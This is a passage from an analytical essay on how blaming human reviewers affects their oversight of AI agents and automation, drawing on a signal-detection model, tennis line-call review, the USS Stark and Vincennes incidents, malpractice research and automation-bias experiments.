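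For blame to correct Joan's incentives, she must also have felt too little of the harm before. This is the case if a wrong acceptance causes a loss of 450 and a wrong override a loss of 50, but she felt only a fifth of each, or 90 and 10. If 90 and 10 were the full losses, blame would make her spend 12 to prevent an expected loss of at most 9.

One-sided blame is also a poor deterrent because it can remove the reason to test a change. With a penalty of 400 for wrong acceptances alone, Joan loses at most 10 by refusing but 12 by testing, so she can refuse the change unread. The penalty of 80 for wrong overrides does better, since it makes the test worthwhile whenever p is between 13% and 87%. But companies rarely review a decision to refuse a sound change.

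Deterrence also gets harder as the AI improves. If one change in 5,000 is faulty and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, a check that costs Joan 12 is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance costs her more than 60,000. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. The paper adds that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity. Blame gives Joan a reason to read more carefully, but no extra time to do it. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

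### Punishing the outcome or the missing check

Real tests miss some faults. Suppose Joan's test costs her only 5 but misses one fault in ten, and she thinks a particular change has a 20% chance of being faulty. With the blame-inflated costs, testing costs 5 plus an expected 9 for the fault she might still miss (20% × 10% × 450), a total of 14. Passing the change on costs 12. She therefore avoids a low-cost test that catches nine faults in ten, because she would take the full blame for any fault it missed.

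With the original costs, the same test comes to 6.8, compared with 8 for refusing and 12 for passing the change on, so she runs it. A penalty for failing to check would give her more reason to do so. It wouldn't punish her for a fault that a proper test had missed, so she would have less reason to hand the case to somebody else. The mock jurors applied a rough version of this rule when they were easier on a radiologist who had read a scan twice.

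A penalty for not checking also doesn't change the 10% threshold if it applies equally to unchecked approvals and unchecked refusals. Suppose the company audits one decision in ten and the penalty for an unchecked one is 50, so the expected penalty is 5. Joan will then pay 12 for a test that reveals the truth whenever p is between about 8% and 30%, the range in which she is least sure what to do. If the expected penalty is more than 12, she'll test everything, including changes that are almost certainly fine. If the company audits only approvals, the expected penalty of 5 halves her threshold for refusing unchecked changes to 5%, which brings back some of the defensive overriding.

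A check is hard to define. An auditor can see whether Joan ran a test but not whether she thought about the result, so she may learn to run tests that look good in the log. Experiments on process and outcome accountability are relevant to how people respond to the two kinds of penalty.

### Line judges and Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis offers a real-world test of whether experts shift their decision threshold when one kind of error has worse consequences than another. In 2006, tournaments began using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, to review officials' calls. The officials still call first, but if a player challenges a call, the stadium screen shows the landing point, and a wrong call is overturned in front of the crowd.

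When officials wrongly call a ball in, the correction usually settles the point. But a wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire also has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review with 589 that had it. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both sets, so the researchers could tell which initial calls were wrong. Under review, mistaken "in" calls were 8.6 percentage points more common among balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls were 4.1 points less common among balls landing up to 20 mm inside it. The officials had apparently become more willing to call close balls in because a mistaken "out" call caused more trouble. Within a match, they also adjusted their close calls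 after a public correction to avoid repeating the mistake, and adjusted them further if the mistake had been an "out" call.

The evidence that officials also became more accurate is weaker. Within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated reduction was close to zero for serves and 2.3 points for other shots, and the latter was only marginally significant. This pattern fits the deterrence argument if extra care helps only when the ball is slow enough.

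Hawk-Eye is used to review people, whereas Joan reviews a machine, and the officials knew about the review before they made any mistake. Tournaments also did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. The consequences for officials were mild, since Hawk-Eye results did not count in their evaluations for the first couple of years. Embarrassment and arguments were apparently enough to change their calls, which suggests that an overseer's threshold could shift without any formal sanction.

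### What the model leaves out

The model treats blame as a penalty, and some of what people feel after an incident fits that description. Shame, for example, can be an addition to A or O. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment in which concern for their image led people to disregard an AI's recommendations even when no money depended on it. They also cite a study of bail judges, whose decisions changed with a lenient recommendation even when the risk information was the same. The study suggests that the recommendation protected the judges from blame, which in the model would be a lower expected penalty for following it.

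Fear is harder to model. A frightened reviewer may be worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones, so blame may lower her d′ as well as move her criterion. She may also misjudge p. After one disaster, Joan might think that one change in ten is faulty when the true figure is one in 5,000, and refuse sound changes because she believes they are dangerous. This looks like defensive practice, but reducing the penalty would not fix it. She would need accurate figures on how often the agent is wrong.

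Checking takes more effort as Joan tires during the day, so a test that seemed worth running on her third request may not seem worth running on her thirty-first. Loyalty affects the original 90 and 10. Joan may check carefully for the patients' sake, even with no penalty, until her employer humiliates her and she cares less about the company's bookings. Blame would then have increased one part of the losses she weighs and reduced another.

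### From the Stark to the Vincennes

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf look like a case of blame lowering a threshold. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) reports that a radar operator had asked to warn the jet away, but his superior told him to wait in case it changed course. The ship sent its first warning when both missiles were already in the air. Reprimands ended the careers of the captain, Glenn Brindel, and the weapons officer (Los Angeles Times, *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*). In the model's terms, they had wrongly accepted an approaching aircraft as harmless.

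On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards his ship.

The official inquiry supports a link between the two incidents, but it does not clearly show that blame was the reason for it. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty lists "the Stark incident" among the main grounds for Rogers's decision to fire. He does not specify whether he means the deaths, the reprimands or the new orders that followed. The report lists 16 indicators that Rogers recalled using, and the Stark is not among them.

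Those new orders could have lowered the threshold for firing even if blame had no effect. After the attack on the Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The rules also assured captains that their superiors would support them if they acted to protect their ships, according to Trainor (1988) in the New York Times. Captains also had a recent example of what a missile could do to a crew.

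Rogers's threshold also probably did not determine his decision to fire. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. By then his crew had told him that it was an F-14, descending and gaining speed. Aegis, the ship's computerised radar and weapons system, showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone. A captain who believed his crew's reports would probably have fired with or without the memory of Brindel, so the main error was in p.

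In *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, Cox (2018) traces part of that error to a mix-up over track numbers. When Rogers asked about the aircraft, he used a number that the computer had reassigned to an American jet, which was in fact descending. Cox also describes Rogers as particularly aggressive and says he had taken the ship into Iranian waters against standing orders. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He was also serving in the Gulf after the attack on the Stark, though he was not in a gunfight at the time.

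The inquiry therefore suggests that people aboard the Vincennes were thinking about the Stark, but it is not good evidence that punishing Brindel helped cause the shootdown. The comparison with AI oversight is also loose, because Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types and did not recommend firing.

The case does contain a missed check. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, wrote that the officer advising Rogers on the air threat could have seen on the console in front of him that the aircraft was climbing. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) suggests that this was harder than it sounds. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times, in combat. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the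 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the decision.

Crist's command had censured an officer, but a memorandum in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) ordered the censure withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names a Commander Lustig as the man faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. While the inquiry was still under way, a senior defence official had told the same newspaper that "you come down on them for the Stark, not for this" (*No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*). Trainor thought the decision not to punish anyone assured all naval officers in the Gulf that Washington would not second-guess them. Many of the officers he describes sympathised with Rogers but were uneasy about absolving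 a captain of his crew's mistakes.

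## What doctors do after they are accused: defensive practice and withdrawal

Two warships are too few to show how people usually behave after being blamed, but medicine offers far more cases. Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021), in *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, cite an estimate that about three-quarters of American physicians face a malpractice allegation during their careers, and hospital records show what physicians do afterwards. Hardly any of the research on accused physicians involves AI, but it measures behaviour after a real accusation, unlike experiments that tell participants in advance that they will be held accountable.

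*Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability for medical AI, defines defensive medicine as a departure from usual or good practice for the sole purpose of avoiding lawsuits and complaints. By this definition, a doctor who orders an extra test to understand a complicated case is not practicing defensively. Economists also ask whether the expected health benefit of the extra care is less than its cost. If a doctor orders a nearly useless scan out of honest worry, it may count as defensive by the economists' definition but not by the first. Researchers also distinguish "positive" defensive medicine, which means doing more for each patient, from "negative" defensive medicine, which means avoiding patients or procedures.

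### Why the date of an accusation is useful

Comparing accused doctors with other doctors would be misleading. In Florida's emergency departments, the accused doctors were seeing more patients than their colleagues even before any claim, which gave them more chances to be sued. Comparing the same doctors before and after a claim is not enough either, because hospitals change over time for many other reasons.

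Carroll and colleagues combined the two comparisons in a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (accused after − accused before) − (unaccused after − unaccused before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected all emergency doctors. The result is the effect of the accusation only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the accusation, so the timing of the claim must not depend on other changes in the doctor's work.

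Malpractice claims come close to meeting this condition because many steps have to happen before one reaches a doctor. A patient has to notice an injury, decide to pursue it and find a lawyer, who consults a medical examiner. Fewer than 2% of patients harmed by negligence make a claim, and some patients make one after appropriate care. In Florida, insurers first recorded a claim an average of five quarters after the injury, at about the time the doctor learned of it for certain. If a doctor's habits change abruptly in the quarter when the claim is recorded, more than a year after the disputed treatment, the claim is the most likely reason.

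The researchers followed 295 accused emergency physicians from two years before the claim to two years after it. They matched this group with 414 unaccused physicians who had similar experience, worked at similar hospitals, and whose patient numbers had followed similar trends. Both groups' patient numbers were roughly stable before the claims.

### Fewer patients, and more spent on each

Before the claims, the accused physicians discharged about 80 more patients a quarter than those who were not accused. Most of that gap disappeared within six months. The estimated effect was 72 fewer discharges a quarter, or 8.7%, and it lasted for the rest of the two years. Carroll and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to either about five fewer shifts a quarter, out of roughly 48, or one and a half fewer patients per shift.

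The accused physicians also spent 5.1% more on each patient they discharged, or about $25 on an average of about $500. They were slightly more likely to order laboratory tests and scans.

Few of the accused doctors left the profession. Their chance of doing any emergency work in Florida fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, and the true change could easily be zero. But they became about 5% less likely to work at the hospital where the injury had happened, and moved to similar hospitals. The data do not show whether the doctors chose to go or the hospitals stopped hiring them. If Joan's transfer request goes through, it may be just as hard to tell from her personnel file why she moved.

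Meetings with lawyers do not explain the drop in patients, since earlier research found that each claim took up only 2.7 to 5 working days. The accused physicians seem to have treated fewer patients at every level of risk, rather than just passing on the difficult ones. Discharges fell by about 8% among both high-risk patients and people with sprains and cuts, and by 10% for conditions of uncertain risk. An emergency doctor can pass on a difficult patient by admitting them to a ward, and admitted patients do not appear in the discharge records. If that explained the drop, discharges would have fallen most among high-risk patients, who are often admitted, and least among people with sprains and cuts.

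### Correction or self-protection

The findings so far could be good news, because a doctor who sees fewer patients and investigates each one more thoroughly may be taking the care that the accusing patient wanted.

Carroll and colleagues looked for signs that the doctors were correcting a particular mistake. A doctor who had missed a stroke, for example, should mainly change how they treat patients with headaches and similar complaints. But spending rose by 6.1% for patients who resembled the claimant and 5.4% for patients who did not, a difference well within the margin of error. Doctors also reacted about as strongly to claims that ended without any payment. After those claims, discharges fell by 8.9%, compared with 8.1% after large payments, and spending per patient rose by 5.7%. Physicians with several claims did not respond more strongly than physicians with one, so the reaction was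 not confined to a few poor performers.

This pattern suggests defensiveness more than correction, but neither comparison is decisive. A doctor who misses one stroke might conclude that they send all patients home too quickly, and take more care with broken wrists too. An unpaid claim can also involve a real error. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 73% of claims with merit led to compensation. The Florida records also leave out the flimsiest accusations, because they include claims resolved in the doctor's favour only if a court approved a settlement or the insurer spent at least $5,000 investigating.

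The types of scan give a little more evidence. Head scans for uncomplicated headaches, which rarely help the patient, rose by 2.2 percentage points from 42%. Chest scans often do help patients with cancer or chronic lung disease who are short of breath or have chest pain, and these scans did not rise. But the increase in head scans seems to have begun before the claims arrived, so the accusation may not have caused it.

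Carroll and colleagues call their results consistent with defensive medicine but not definitive, because they could not measure the value of all the extra care. The discharge records do not follow patients to other hospitals or wards, so they do not show whether the accused doctors caught more strokes. In signal detection terms, the doctors became more willing to order tests, but the study cannot show whether they became better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

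*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains why self-protection and better care can be hard to separate. In its model, a doctor who expects closer scrutiny has a stronger incentive to gather information, and a more informative diagnosis never makes the patient's expected outcome worse. But a more informative diagnosis usually costs more, so a defensive scan can have some medical value and still not be worth its price.

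### What happens to colleagues

In *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, Fang, Li and Xiang (2025) linked health insurance claims from a Chinese city to malpractice lawsuits. After a lawsuit, physicians turned away high-risk patients, operated less, and ordered more diagnostic tests and more traditional Chinese medicine, but patient outcomes did not improve.

An earlier version of *Fear and Risk Perception* linked the changes to worse patient outcomes. The current version reports only that outcomes did not improve, so the evidence that the changes wasted effort is stronger than the evidence that they harmed patients.

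The effect spread to departments that the lawsuit had not named, and it disappeared within ten weeks. Clinically similar departments reacted more strongly, which Fang and colleagues think happened because the case was more vivid for people who did similar work. Staff learning from the case could also produce this pattern, but useful learning should have helped patients and lasted longer than ten weeks.

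The researchers attribute the reaction mainly to fear and other psychological burdens. Physicians reacted similarly whether the hospital won or lost the lawsuit, and they reacted far more strongly to a non-fatal assault on a colleague, even though an assault is no evidence that anyone's treatment decisions were wrong. The hospital's previous experience of lawsuits also made no difference. A physician who was calmly updating an estimate of legal risk should learn much less from a new lawsuit at a hospital that has had many than at one that has had few.

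Physicians in Florida reacted similarly when a patient made a claim against a colleague in the same practice. *Defensive medicine and malpractice* (Reynolds, 2019) describes Dan Ly's analysis of 361 physicians treating older patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme. In the quarter after the claim, they ordered 2.3 advanced scans per 100 visits, 0.78 more than in the quarter before, an increase of about half. The increase shrank sharply in the following quarter, and it came mainly after claims in which the patient had died. Ly noted that he could not tell whether the physicians feared lawsuits or wanted to avoid similar injuries.

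Both studies found that colleagues reacted for weeks or a few months, while the accused emergency physicians were still seeing fewer patients two years later. One possible reason is that an accusation against a named doctor takes a long time to resolve, more than two years on average for the Florida claims. When a claim ended early, the doctor's discharges fell by 2.1% and then recovered, compared with a fall of 10.2% when the claim lasted longer. The difference between the two groups is not quite statistically significant, and claims that end early may be milder to begin with.

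Other Chinese research contradicts parts of this account. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *The short- and long-run effects of medical malpractice lawsuits on medical spending*, found that each additional lawsuit raised a hospital's spending per visit by 2.8% in the same year and by as much as 8.8% in the long run. That is hard to reconcile with a reaction that fades in ten weeks, unless hospitals also make lasting changes. For example, a new testing rule written after a lawsuit could raise spending for years, even if the doctors have stopped worrying.

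In HKUST IEMS's *Thought Leadership Brief #90*, Kim and Li (2024) report that the effect of a lawsuit did depend on whether the hospital won or lost. At hospitals that lost, the number of MRI scans that found nothing wrong rose by 80.9%. At hospitals that won, it did not change significantly. The managers who paid the compensation may have changed their policy after losing, whereas the fear that Fang and colleagues describe could begin with the lawsuit itself. Lawsuits also increased negative results much more than positive ones, which suggests that doctors lowered their threshold for ordering scans more than they improved their judgment about who needed one.

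### Studies that found little or no change

The main contrary result also comes from emergency medicine. *Emergency Physician Practice Changes After Being Named in a Malpractice Claim* (Carlson, Foster and colleagues, 2020) studied 65 accused physicians and 140 colleagues at 59 emergency departments in 11 states. The data covered about 1.7 million visits, according to NEJM Clinician, from 12 months before a claim until up to 23 months after it. The study found no significant change in how often the accused physicians admitted patients, how much care they gave per visit, how quickly they worked or how long patients stayed.

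Patients did become happier. The accused physicians rose by 6.5 percentile ranks in a standard patient satisfaction survey, and by 10.5 where the claim concerned a missed diagnosis. The first estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from less than 1 rank to more than 12. Still, it's the clearest sign in this literature that an accusation might lead to something patients value. The doctors may have listened and explained more. Doing so also helps protect them from another lawsuit, since many claims follow a breakdown in communication, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Satisfaction scores can't show whether the doctors wanted to help patients or avoid being sued, or whether their diagnoses improved.

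The two studies probably disagree about the intensity of care because their designs differ. The small sample does not explain the disagreement, because Carlson and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.5% with a standard error of 1 percentage point, which makes a 5% rise on their measure very unlikely.

| | Carroll and colleagues | Carlson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accused physicians | 295 | 65 |
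| Compared with | Similar physicians in Florida | Colleagues in the same departments |
| Starting point | Insurer's first record of the claim | Formal filing |
| Minimum record for each physician | Four years | Eight months |
| Intensity of care | Cost of each discharge, adjusted for the patient's condition | Monthly average for each physician |
| Number of patients seen | Measured | Not measured |

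Carroll and colleagues reran their analysis with a shorter record, quarterly averages and the lawsuit date as the starting point. The estimated increase shrank from 5.1% to 0.8% and was no longer significant. They single out the shorter record as important. Using the lawsuit date could also hide an effect by counting some of the doctors' reaction as normal behaviour. In Florida, a lawsuit typically came two quarters after the first report, and the accused doctors had already cut back by then.

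The comparison group may also have hidden some of the effect. If a claim frightens the whole department, as the Chinese study and Ly's analysis suggest, the accused doctors' colleagues will order more tests too. The two groups will then look similar, even though both have changed.

A survey of American radiologists ran into the same difficulty. Radiologists recall a woman for further tests when her screening mammogram looks suspicious. Joann Elmore and colleagues compared 124 radiologists' questionnaire answers with their recall rates. AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls* reports that 72.4% thought concern about lawsuits had increased their recommendations for further imaging. Yet the recall rate was 8.9% among radiologists who had faced a claim unrelated to mammography, and 11.2% among those who had never faced one. Radiologists who worried more about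 malpractice did not recall more women either.

Elmore's team suggested that the radiologists had overestimated their own reaction, or that all of them were practising defensively whether or not they had been sued. The survey data don't show which explanation is right. The survey also compared different people at one time, so the radiologists with claims may have differed from the rest before they were sued. Their claims could have been years old, and a reaction that lasts ten weeks would have ended long before the questionnaire arrived.

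Surveys may also overstate withdrawal. RSNA's *Medical Malpractice Concerns Lead to More Breast Biopsies* (2005) mentions a related study in which a third of radiologists had considered giving up mammograms because of malpractice concerns, but considering it is not the same as doing it. In Florida, almost all the accused emergency physicians stayed in practice. In *Nature, Characteristics, and Reported Experiences of Medical Malpractice Disputes Among Egyptian Physicians*, 81.2% of doctors who had been through a dispute reported disturbed sleep and 92.0% scored high or very high for defensive medicine, but these figures do not establish that the disputes caused the defensive habits.

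Whether a study finds defensive practice can depend on which outcome it measures. *Increased Perception of Malpractice Liability and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* examined court rulings in Taiwan that made doctors feel more exposed to lawsuits. The obstetricians most at risk ordered more laboratory tests but were no more likely to perform caesareans, so a study that counted only caesareans would have found no reaction. Unlike an operation, a blood test rarely injures anyone, so a nervous doctor can add one without creating a new risk.

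Those obstetricians were reacting to a greater threat of lawsuits, not to an accusation, and studies of the threat alone have had mixed results. According to ACEP Now (2015), emergency physicians did not order fewer CT scans or admit fewer patients after legal reforms protected them from claims short of gross negligence. Many other reforms limit the money a patient can win, which insurance usually pays, but do little to spare an accused doctor the lost time, lost sleep and damaged reputation. Insurance Journal's *Doctors' Fear of Lawsuits Trumps State Malpractice Tort Reforms* (2013) describes a study in which doctors' worry about lawsuits predicted how many tests they ordered, while their actual legal risk did not.

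### The accusation and the injury

An accused doctor usually also has an injured patient, and the injury alone might have made the doctor more cautious. In the same way, Joan might be more careful on Tuesday because patients missed treatment, regardless of what anyone said at Monday's meeting.

Because claims came long after the injuries, Carroll and colleagues could examine the two dates separately. Doctors' patient numbers and spending did not change significantly around the date of the injury. At the date of the claim, after accounting for other events in the case, discharges fell by 60 a quarter and spending per patient rose by 3.3%.

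But an emergency doctor often does not know that anything has gone wrong. In one of the Florida claims, a doctor diagnosed a migraine and sent the patient home, and about nine days later the patient was found to have a brain haemorrhage. The doctor may have learned of the haemorrhage and the accusation at the same time. So the lack of any reaction at the date of the injury does not show that doctors do not react to injuries they know about.

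The study's comparison of injuries is better evidence. It found no meaningful difference between how doctors reacted to claims over permanent injuries and over temporary ones. If they were reacting mainly to the news that they had hurt somebody, permanent injuries should have affected them more. Together with the reaction to unpaid claims, this suggests that being accused had an effect of its own. Ly's analysis points the other way, since colleagues reacted mainly to claims involving a death, though a death is also the kind of case most likely to make people afraid of lawsuits.

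A patient's death that does not lead to a lawsuit is the closest example here of a bad outcome without blame. According to an early summary of the Chinese research, posted on Jia Xiang's *Working Papers* page, physicians ordinarily became more conservative after a patient died, but less conservative if the death came shortly after a lawsuit. So a bad outcome can make physicians more cautious by itself, and recent blame can apparently reverse that effect, though it is unclear why. The current abstract includes only the finding that reactions to a death depend on how recent the last lawsuit was. Deaths and lawsuits also differ in more than blame, so comparing physicians' reactions to them would not isolate the effect of blame.

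Doctors' accounts suggest mixed motives. In a Massachusetts survey summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Perspectives of emergency clinicians about medical errors resulting in patient harm* (2022), emergency clinicians feared both legal action and harming patients. In ACEP Now, a researcher on the gross-negligence study argued that doctors are very reluctant to take risks with their patients, and suggested that "perhaps defensive medicine is really just medicine." That seems too generous, given how doctors in Florida changed after unsuccessful claims, but doctors' reluctance to take risks is a good reason not to count every extra test after an incident as a response to blame.

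### Overseers who cannot choose their cases

The Florida emergency physicians are a closer match for Joan than the Chinese physicians, who could turn away high-risk patients. Joan has to take whatever the agent sends her, and emergency physicians have limited choice of patients. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be why the Florida physicians did not single out risky cases to avoid. A survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, found a similar pattern. More than four-fifths said malpractice concerns affected their use of scans and their record-keeping, while about a third said they avoided patients who seemed likely to sue.

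An overseer with a fixed queue should therefore be more likely to add checks, notes and second opinions than to avoid difficult cases. But the Florida physicians also saw fewer patients, which may have given them time to do more for each one, and Joan cannot reduce her load that way. A 9% reduction would take nearly three changes a day off her thirty. If the agent keeps producing thirty, a colleague takes the other three, the queue grows, or Joan keeps up by reading less of each change. The same anxiety that made a doctor slower could then make her skim.

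An extra test is also less useful to the operator than to a doctor, unless it is independent of the agent. A blood test gives a doctor new information about the patient. Asking the agent whether it is sure, or rerunning a scanner that has already missed the fault, adds an entry to the log but little new information.

AI may change which choice looks safest to doctors who use it. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians interviewed worried about colleagues relying on AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. One said they felt much more comfortable prescribing a drug after speaking to the patient's specialist or recording that they had read the specialist's notes. Three were unsure how AI would change the customs that doctors use to limit their legal risk. If agreement with the AI comes to serve the same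 purpose as a specialist's note, accused doctors might protect themselves by deferring to the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives them some reason to do so, as it reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are in greater danger of losing a malpractice suit. None of the studies of accused doctors measured deference to a machine.

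Other doctors may avoid the AI. The lawyers in *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026) expected patients harmed by a medical AI tool to sue the doctor they had met face to face. They thought most such claims would fail but could still damage the doctor's reputation and peace of mind. They also thought doctors would have an incentive not to use a tool they believed might harm patients. The Florida results support the lawyers' concern about failed claims. A doctor with a choice of tools can withdraw from using the AI without treating fewer patients. Joan's whole job is to review the agent, so she would have to leave the job to avoid it.

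Doctors could react more or less strongly to a malpractice claim than Joan does to Monday's meeting. A claim can last for years, but it usually comes through lawyers and insurers, and most doctors know colleagues who have had one. Joan was named in front of everyone she works with. If she is like the Florida physicians whose claims ended without payment, the effect will remain even if the company later finds that no reasonable reviewer would have caught the fault. Ending the matter quickly might help more, but someone would have to tell her it was over, and the head of engineering never opened an investigation that could be closed.

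## Whether accountability makes people check the machine or defer to it

The records of accused doctors show that an accusation can change how people work, but they don't show whether it makes people check a machine or defer to it. Experimenters have studied that question since the 1990s, mostly with students at simulated controls. Several found that people rely on automation less blindly when they know they will have to answer for their work. These results support the deterrence argument, in which blame gives an overseer a reason to check, and they are the main challenge to the view that blame harms oversight. But the participants learned that they were accountable before they began the task, whereas Joan's boss blamed her after a failure, and that difference may matter a great deal.

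### How people treat an aid that is usually right

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate.

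Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so too much faith in it does not explain these errors. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both.

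Students who had the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where it worked. Skitka's figures imply that the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 points when it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the gains and losses would cancel out once the aid failed at about one event in five. A manager who looks only at total errors could therefore miss automation bias completely, because it shows up in the cases where the machine fails, which Joan's company employs her to catch.

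*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, reports that both experts and novices become complacent about automation, and that simple practice does not solve the problem. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as the joystick did for Skitka's students and thirty other requests did for Joan. The problem extends beyond old cockpit equipment. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance.

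### Telling people in advance that they will have to answer

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that people in a simulated cockpit showed significantly less automation bias if they saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. This was an early sign that accountability might help, but people who see themselves as accountable may be more careful to begin with.

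In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick assigned accountability to people themselves. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission errors (missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it) and fewer commission errors (following the automation when it was wrong).

Accountability also helped in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. So accountability can offset some of the harm from a bad aid. This is weaker evidence about a system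 like Joan's agent, which might be wrong once in thousands of changes, because its reviewer gets very little practice at catching errors.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers later examined the pilots' self-reports, they found that those with an internalised sense of accountability double-checked the automation more.

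The study doesn't establish that instilling a sense of accountability in staff would make them double-check, though it is sometimes taken to mean that organisations should do this. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and double-check, without one causing the other. The researchers tried changing what they could control, and it made no difference.

A more recent experiment with AI had similar results to the one with pilots. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave 93 people, most of them psychology students, a dashboard that rated job applicants. Some groups knew only that the dashboard assessed suitability, while the others believed AI might have produced the ratings. Participants had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants for one job, then repeated the task for a second job. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each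 job, which participants could find only by opening an applicant's details.

One group read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Another group read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A control group read neither message.

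People in the responsibility group were more likely to report that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible, but their click records did not clearly show more checking. On the first job they opened an average of 10.5 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had read the warning about errors opened 15.2, a statistically significant increase. The experiment was small, however. The plausible effect of the responsibility message ranges from about four fewer pages than the control group to about eight more, so the message may have had a useful effect that the researchers could not detect.

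The extra checking did not lead to better choices either. On the second job, the only statistically significant increase was among people who had read the warning, who made more use of transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Those transcripts could not reveal the planted errors. All three groups picked more than four of the five right applicants on average, so they had little room to improve. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages chose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second, though careful people may simply be better at both checking and choosing.

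If the result holds elsewhere, overseers need to hear how the system fails more than who will be blamed. Joan's boss could have used Monday's meeting to show every reviewer how a missing end time had gone unnoticed.

Accountability helped students in a cockpit, but not pilots or people choosing job applicants. Kupfer and colleagues cite one explanation from Skitka's team, which is that participants in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them. Pilots in a simulator probably expect it even more. Telling people they are accountable can't add much if they already feel accountable, as Joan did before Monday because her name was on every approval.

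Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tried to avoid this problem by making the comparison group expect less scrutiny. Forty people played a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in both partners' scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability or the belief that someone was watching caused the differences. The comparison group was also unlike overseers at work, few of whom believe that nobody is keeping records.

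Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments are short. A reviewer has to stay alert for months between serious faults, which is harder than staying alert for a student's hour-long session, and a warning she heard in January may have little effect by June.

### Before taking a position and after

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has a theory of when accountability improves thinking. It assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. If they know what their audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, it is easiest to move towards the audience's view. If they don't know the audience's view, they have to anticipate objections, which makes them think harder and more critically. Once they have committed to a position, they put most of their effort into defending it.

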